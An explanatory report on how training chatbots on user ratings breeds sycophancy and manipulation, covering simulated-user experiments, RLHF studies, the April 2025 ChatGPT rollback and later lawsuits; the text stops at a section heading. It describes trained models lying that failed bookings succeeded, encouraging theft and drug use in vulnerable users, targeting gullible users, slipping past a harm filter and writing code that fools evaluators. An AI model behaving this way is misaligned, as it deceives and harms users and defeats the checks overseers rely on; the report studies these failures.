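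Language models also played the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the answer from 1 to 10. Its ratings were not realistic enough in the advice setting, so Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there. They had first tried asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but real users give such feedback sparingly, and the models were bad at imitating this. Instead, out of every 160 conversations, they treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

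The model in training was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Williams and colleagues tuned it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely. KTO doesn't need pairs of answers or a separate reward model, so it suits thumbs ratings better than standard RLHF does. The updated model then held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training continued from the latest version. Training stopped when the average rating levelled off, and the researchers examined the version with the highest rating, which a developer would probably choose to release.

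### What the model learned

Meta had already given Llama-3-8B-Instruct safety training, and at the start the model behaved well in almost every conversation outside the advice setting. Although KTO could reinforce only answers that the model itself produced, training led to harmful ones within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as it went on.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets says she is thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan, and suggests watching the inventory closely so that nobody notices.

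The booking tool always returned an error, which the simulated users could not see and disliked being told about. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the advice setting, the model left out the risks of what the user was considering, and many more users went ahead with it. Political flattery was common before training and increased with it.

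The same kinds of harm appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters. Another training method, in which the model imitated only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. For example, it recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a restaurant owner who was three days off the drug, so that he could keep his job. The training had not involved written reasoning, yet the model's reasoning had shifted to support the answers that training rewarded. The researchers are cautious about inferring intent from this, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and they had used a very forceful prompt to get detailed explanations.

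### How 2% of users get different answers

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues thought this was especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people value a hard truth, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it encouraged them. The other users had profiles that suggested independence, and they rated good advice highly. The model's input included the profiles but not which answers each user would reward. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the others normally.

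The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why a group's small size is little protection. With the prompt $x$ written in, it is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The prompt includes everything the model can see about the user. Each prompt has its own constant $Z(x)$, and the formula does not include the number of users who send that prompt. At the optimum, a rare kind of user therefore gets answers fitted to her ratings as closely as a common kind does. KTO uses a different training formula, but it also lets the answer depend on the prompt.

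If the model could not tell the groups apart, the majority would protect the minority. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful answer six points above a good one, and everyone else rates it six points below. A model that had to answer everyone alike would change its average rating by

$$0.02\times 6-0.98\times 6=-5.76$$

by switching to the harmful answer, so it would have every reason not to. If it can tell them apart, it gains six points with the gameable users and loses nothing with the rest.

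Training only on extreme ratings can make a small group even more influential. If the group is 2% of users, it accounts for about three conversations in a batch of 160. If those three get the highest ratings, they make up three of the ten positive examples, or 30%. Something similar could happen in a real product if people press thumbs-up mostly when an answer pleases them intensely.

The model could learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, it learned the harmful behaviour faster when the only clue was a favourite colour (red for gameable users, blue for the rest) than when it was given an explicit note about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the note may have made the model more careful. When the only clues were subtle hints in the user's opening message, the model had trouble telling the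 two groups apart in a single turn, but not in two. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

### Healthy averages and standard tests

A developer who tracked average satisfaction would see nothing wrong with such a model. If 98% of users rate it 7 out of 10 before and after training, while the gameable 2% raise their rating from 3 to 9 because it has started to agree with them, the average rises from 6.92 to 7.04. A review of 500 random conversations would include about ten with gameable users, and the reviewer would have to recognise the problem in those ten.

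Published tests did no better at detecting the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says she likes it. They also ran a toxicity test, in which the model completes unfinished sentences. The retrained models often scored the same as the original model even when every user in training had been gameable, and there was no difference when only 2% had been.

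The tests probably missed the problem because none of their prompts resembled a troubled user looking for permission. It is less likely that the model had learned something too narrow to matter elsewhere, since some of the harmful behaviour carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. Another language model could recognise the openly harmful therapy and political answers when it read conversations like those used in training, but only the developer can run that check because outsiders do not have those conversations.

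### Two remedies that partly failed

Companies that train on user ratings would probably continue safety training too. To imitate this, Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety comparisons into each round, including the one that Bai and colleagues had gathered at Anthropic. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer while its therapy advice remained about as bad.

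The other remedy had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining several did not help further.

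The filter failed in two ways. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful from training on the remaining borderline ones. In booking and advice, the filter often missed subtler manipulation. With filtering, the booking model no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini could see the error message and had explicit instructions that hiding an error from the user counts as deception. When a filter is used, the answers that earn the most reward are those that please the user and get past the filter, so training favors whatever the filter misses.

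### From simulated users to real products

Williams and colleagues aimed to show that this behaviour can arise in plausible conditions, and they do not estimate how common it is in real products. They built in some of the result by writing the instructions under which gameable users rewarded harmful answers, making the booking tool fail every time, and having users who took a harmful step enjoy it and rate the chatbot better afterwards. The findings that matter for real products are the ones they did not build in, that a well-behaved model discovered these answers so quickly and that it learned which users to give them to.

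Real people don't divide neatly into two profiles by vulnerability. The same person may want honest advice one day and reassurance another, and the clues in her messages will be less reliable than a colour that always matches how she rates. Targeting should therefore be less accurate with real users, as it was when the openings were identical.

The training also relied more heavily on user ratings than a company's normally would. A company would usually combine them with paid comparisons and other rewards, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiment with 75% safety data comes closest to such a mixture, and its results are not reassuring, but the safety data came from general collections. Comparisons of good and bad answers to people in the same kind of trouble as the simulated users might work better. Another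 weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both served as the filter and measured most of the harm, so the results may also leave out some of the harm it missed as a filter.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that even one user's prompts and votes can lastingly change a model's behaviour for all its users.

### Real people judging wrong answers

Another experiment from the same year fooled real people, so it avoids the most obvious objection to the study with simulated users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. They used tasks with known solutions, so they could check whether the answers people judged correct were actually correct.

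Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests of its correctness. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

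For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
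| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly ever more correct. In one reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. They were making an effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

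The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, and even its incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

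When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, since the reward there was a stand-in for it. The time limits were also short, and people with an hour per program would presumably catch more errors. Each model went through RLHF only once, so the experiment did not test repeated retraining. It does suggest that another round of ratings from the same people would not correct the models well, because those people would approve many of the errors.

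### Newer models and other explanations

Both experiments used small models that were old by 2026, and newer models might resist this training better or exploit it better. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found evidence of both in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings, made half of the simulated users gameable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its answers became for gameable users than for the others.

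Larger models showed a much smaller gap in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap, where −1 would mean the gap always shrank as size increased) but a larger one in advice and politics (+0.81 and +0.72). The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, while in the advice setting the only sign of vulnerability was a message that seemed to be fishing for approval. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy, and the correlation came close to the therapy result only after they had added the therapist role and the description of the user and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better at exploiting a subtle hint, but also to respond better to an explicit warning, which is rarely available with real users.

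The protection in therapy came from safety training, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. The training method may also have helped. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a harmful answer that the model almost never wrote had little chance of being rewarded. Williams and colleagues chose the best ten of 160 conversations, which makes it easier for one unusual answer to enter training.

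They also qualify the earlier finding about standard tests. Most safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, but a sycophancy test was a good predictor in the advice setting (safer scores had a correlation of −0.87 with the gap), though not in therapy. These users were also simulated, and the largest model was still far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the results do not establish how a current product would behave.

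There is also some doubt about how much sycophancy comes from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly documented models through each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began. This is compatible with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, since a tendency can begin in one stage and grow in another. In the political setting of Williams and colleagues, for example, flattery was already common at the start and user ratings increased it. But a developer who only cleaned up the ratings would leave the original tendency in place.

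### Asking for the rating later

Many of these harmful answers earn a good rating only because the user hasn't yet seen the outcome. A traveller may be pleased to hear that her flight is booked, then find out at the airport that it isn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore proposed collecting the rating after the outcome is known. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating, because that rating reflects what the user expects, but exaggerating helps much less once the user knows what happened.

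Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones may be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. It rates the chatbot only after being shown the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the customer wanted. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot's sales talk does not affect it, so training does not reward the chatbot for trying to distort it.

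They scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, a product without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction rose during training whether ratings were given immediately or after the outcome, but real value fell below zero with immediate ratings and rose with the later ones.

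Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for a product to meet an assigned requirement. Right after the conversation, participants rated their satisfaction about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once they learned what they had bought, the first score fell to 2.65, while the second was 3.71. The average real value was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

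Shopping suits this method unusually well because a single fact determines whether the advice was good. The same approach would probably stop a booking assistant from inventing reservations. It is less promising for therapy, where harm may take months to appear and have several causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need a more elaborate simulation. Political flattery may never lead to an outcome that the user regrets. Hindsight can also mislead when harm depends on chance, as with the reheated rice.

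## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after its own tests failed to catch the problem. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train the model. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after it had reached all users. Experiments with simulated users can't show whether a company's own tests would catch such a model before its release.

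### From release to rollback

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began rolling out the April version on Thursday the 24th, finished on Friday, and monitored how people used it over the weekend. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported.

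When a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

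### How several rewards combine

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. It takes into account whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The company hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

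A signal's influence on the choice between two answers depends on its weight and on how far apart it scores them. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer about the cereal café 1 point above a flattering one, while a new signal based on thumbs scores the flattering answer 2 points higher (these numbers are invented). With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs, the frank answer still leads by

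$$1\times 1-0.3\times 2=0.4.$$

Once the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback exceeds 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher than the frank one. The primary signal still favours the frank answer as strongly as before, but the thumbs feedback now outweighs it.

OpenAI develops many small changes separately, tests each one, and then combines them into a single model. Testing them separately can miss a problem that no single change would cause. Suppose a second change, to the model's memory, helps it tailor its praise to the user so well that the primary signal scores the frank answer only 0.5 higher than the flattering one. On its own, this change also leaves the frank answer ahead. With both changes, the frank answer's lead is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. If the model starts out evenly split between the two answers and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5, it gives the flattering answer 12% of the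 time with neither change, 31% with the thumbs feedback alone, 27% with the memory change alone, and 55% with both.

OpenAI gave a similar but more tentative explanation. Its "early assessment" was that changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company didn't say what the primary signal was or report training the same model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to measure that signal's contribution. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that its teams had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

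The thumbs data were not entirely new either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, and attributes the April version's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The April update may therefore have changed how the ratings entered training and how much they counted, more than whether OpenAI used them.

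### A published example of the trade-off

Meta has published the reward weights for a similar experiment. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety for each and varying only the weight on hearts.

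| Weight on hearts | Hearts received in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same. Han and colleagues think this is unavoidable when the total amount of optimisation is fixed, because optimising for hearts leaves less for everything else. Safety scores also fell. The paper nonetheless says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. However, Han and colleagues preferred the version with the smaller weight.

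The farewells came from a pattern in the training data. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to end conversations early, and in one case it said goodbye on every turn to a user typing gibberish. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

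The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million prompts, but it accompanied a change in tone across all the other replies. The statistical test for the smaller gain is somewhat lenient because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

Meta used each reward with its own set of prompts, so the weighted sum above only approximates its method. OpenAI also used a different model and different signals. Meta's results still make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because a modest weight on a sparse signal changed a large model's personality while the weights on the other rewards stayed the same.

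### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI runs *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of problems before users see it. They cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the April version generally did well on them. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not flatter users. The company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process. It could have used an existing test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, and others were public by 2023. Such tests can miss a model that flatters only a few users, as Williams and colleagues found, but the April version praised people so freely that a standard test would probably have detected the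 sycophancy.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics, including suicide and health, but it used its measures of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The tests could therefore miss a chatbot encouraging a well-meaning person's bad idea, especially if the conversation did not touch on a topic they covered.

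Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the model at length in what the company calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, some of them thought the April version felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. However, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts conflict on whether anyone named the problem before release, but in both, testers had doubts and OpenAI released the model anyway.

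The A/B test outweighed those doubts. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

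This test could not have exposed the error. Suppose a user's approval of an answer is its quality $q$ plus a bonus $f$ for flattery. The new version's lead over the old one is then

$$\Delta q+\Delta f.$$

If quality falls by 1 and the flattery bonus rises by 3, the new version wins the A/B test by 2, and a larger test would only measure that difference more precisely. The thumbs reward also favours the total of quality and flattery. A good A/B result therefore confirms that training raised approval, but doesn't show whether better answers or more flattery raised it. Meta's data show that a reward and a live test can agree closely. Across ten versions of its chatbot, none optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using that score for release decisions only alongside separate checks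 of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

People return to what pleases them, so return visits are a less independent measure than they seem. At Meta, new users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to expect a version tuned for approval to do well on return visits too, as HH did.

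It is less clear why the model pleased its test users and then annoyed so many people within a weekend. The most vocal users may not have been typical. Or people in the A/B test may have seen only the praise for their own ideas, whereas after the full release they could read online that ChatGPT was praising everyone else just as highly. In either case, OpenAI could learn something from public complaints that it could not learn from ratings of single answers.

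The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. When a developer releases in steps and each version combines many changes, rolling back far enough to remove a fault that has built up over several versions also removes the improvements.

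### Why ratings favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had looked for this bias in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from paid workers. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the worker's choice from those features. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

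Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won a comparison, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. All five assistants they tested were sycophantic in some way. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer.

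These results leave open when a mild preference for agreement will make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives an exact condition. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it with probability $p$ before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers the model might give, and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the new probability of agreement is

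$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

and subtracting $p$ gives

$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the error, so one round changes its agreement very little. If $m_1$ is 1.65 times $m_0$, one round raises agreement from 2% to about 3%, but from 30% to 41%.

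When training is gentle, the condition for agreement to rise is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Harder training gives more influence to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The average reward is then 1 for correcting and 0.05 for agreeing. If the model starts evenly split, training with $\beta=1$ lowers the probability of agreement from 50% to 48%. Training with $\beta=0.5$ raises it to 97%, nearly all of it from the rare answers that score 5.

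The paper also relates the reward to people's choices. If the reward model can fit those choices exactly, the average reward favours agreement when people's log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive on average. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. For example, if they win 55% of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of pair, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, their average log-odds are about −0.11 and the reward favours correction. A mild preference for flattery can therefore do little harm as long as raters strongly prefer correction in the worst cases.

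To see how often the condition holds, the researchers wrote false beliefs into factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions and favoured the correcting answers on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model agree more on the first group of questions and less on the second. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the answers may differ from those it would write without those instructions, which are the ones the theorem depends on.

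Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. If she holds a false belief, she will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater might know the belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures this but does not test it.

More recent evidence narrows the case against preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that earlier work often counted agreement as sycophancy even when the user was right. They had a language model judge whether the claims in three sets of human comparisons were valid and how strongly each answer endorsed them.

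| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena's visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The remaining pairs were ties. Much of the gap came from cases where it was appropriate to agree, such as with a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

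When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with +3.4 among Anthropic's workers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This exception is important for the ChatGPT case because Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, so they are more like the people who rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down than the other two groups are. Anthropic's workers also wrote their own messages, so authorship alone can't explain the difference, but they were doing a job and may have cared less about being told they were right. Even a small gap can have a large effect, since enough training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

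### Possible corrections, and newer measurements

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ is just large enough to hold agreement at its level before training, and the paper proves that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible. The correction requires a detector that can recognise agreement with an error, including implied agreement. Training would then favour whatever the detector misses, as happened with the filter in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

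Replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values. The researchers had selected the values because they made a judge favour sycophantic answers, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

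To measure sycophancy in finished models, they wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing claims they had labelled in advance with categories such as invalid or contested. A language model grader sorts each response into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flags responses that fail to challenge a claim that needed correction. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on about 92% of the examples used to check it. The grader marks challenges to valid claims as a different kind of error, so a model that disagrees with everyone gets no credit for them.

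Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised agreement, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. Long analytical text lowered it slightly, so input length can't be the cause. The April update changed ChatGPT's memory, and in May 2025 OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer profile result makes a broad effect more likely, although it comes from other models and fixed profiles. Each test also ends after one response, so it can't detect sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation.

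### New release rules and the return of user signals

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good, a policy that would have stopped the April update. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even minor updates and describe their known limitations.

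The company's first post had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. A person who follows bad advice and regrets it may lower her rating later, as the shoppers did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. But if the company measures satisfaction by return visits, HH would have passed, since its users came back more often.

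In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to recognise harmful patterns over many exchanges. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Earlier versions may have led these users to expect warmth, and so changed how they judged the next model, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't show what caused the attachment.

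Commercial pressure added to the complaints. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then Altman was promising adults a friendlier ChatGPT, and users could choose among several personalities.

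On 1 December Altman went further and, in a memo, called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). A news report that Low (2025) reposted on his blog adds that the memo asked for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. OpenAI had partly blamed this kind of data for the April update, which it had rolled back seven months earlier. "Better use" could mean relying more on the ratings, but it could also mean cleaning them or checking them against other evidence. Neither report shows how OpenAI changed its training.

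### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then several lawsuits concerned the model, and their claims remain allegations. Complaints from November 2025, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event in May 2024. In June 2026 the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company and Altman. She alleges that deliberate design choices put engagement ahead of her daughter's safety. At least 18 related cases were already part of a coordinated proceeding in California, and Florida had sued earlier that month.

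Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes a complaint in which a family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer their son's questions about drug use, but began to advise him after GPT-4o arrived in 2024. They say he died after following its advice. Another suit, reported in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o encouraged a woman to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and hide this from her doctors. She died the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, and eight states have also sued over alleged harm to users.

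OpenAI called the epilepsy case heartbreaking. In both that case and the overdose case, it said that the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models respond better in urgent situations. This reply does not address whether the company should have found the faults before release. The suits also cover much more than the April update. Carrier's mother, for example, cites messages from January 2024 to July 2025, while HH was available for less than a week. Even if her claims succeed, they would not establish how much harm came from the thumbs signal and how much from other design choices in GPT-4o.

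## Meta's companion chatbots: fifteen model versions trained for engagement

OpenAI looked at ratings and return visits when deciding whether to release a model, whereas Meta trained its AI characters to keep people using them. The characters are chatbots with invented personalities that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users in Hungary, for example, can choose Lily for storytelling or Lorena for travel, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A szülők leselkedhetnek, miről beszélget gyermekük a chatbottal Facebookon, Messengerben, Instagramon* (2026). People can also create their own characters.

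Meta calls the training process CharacterFlywheel. In March 2026 it published results for fifteen successive versions of the model behind the characters, seven built before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. Meta writes that the work ended in April 2025, but its release table, the source of the dates below, lists the last version on 25 March. A seven-day test of that version would have run into April, which may explain the difference.

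### Earlier chatbots trained to keep people talking

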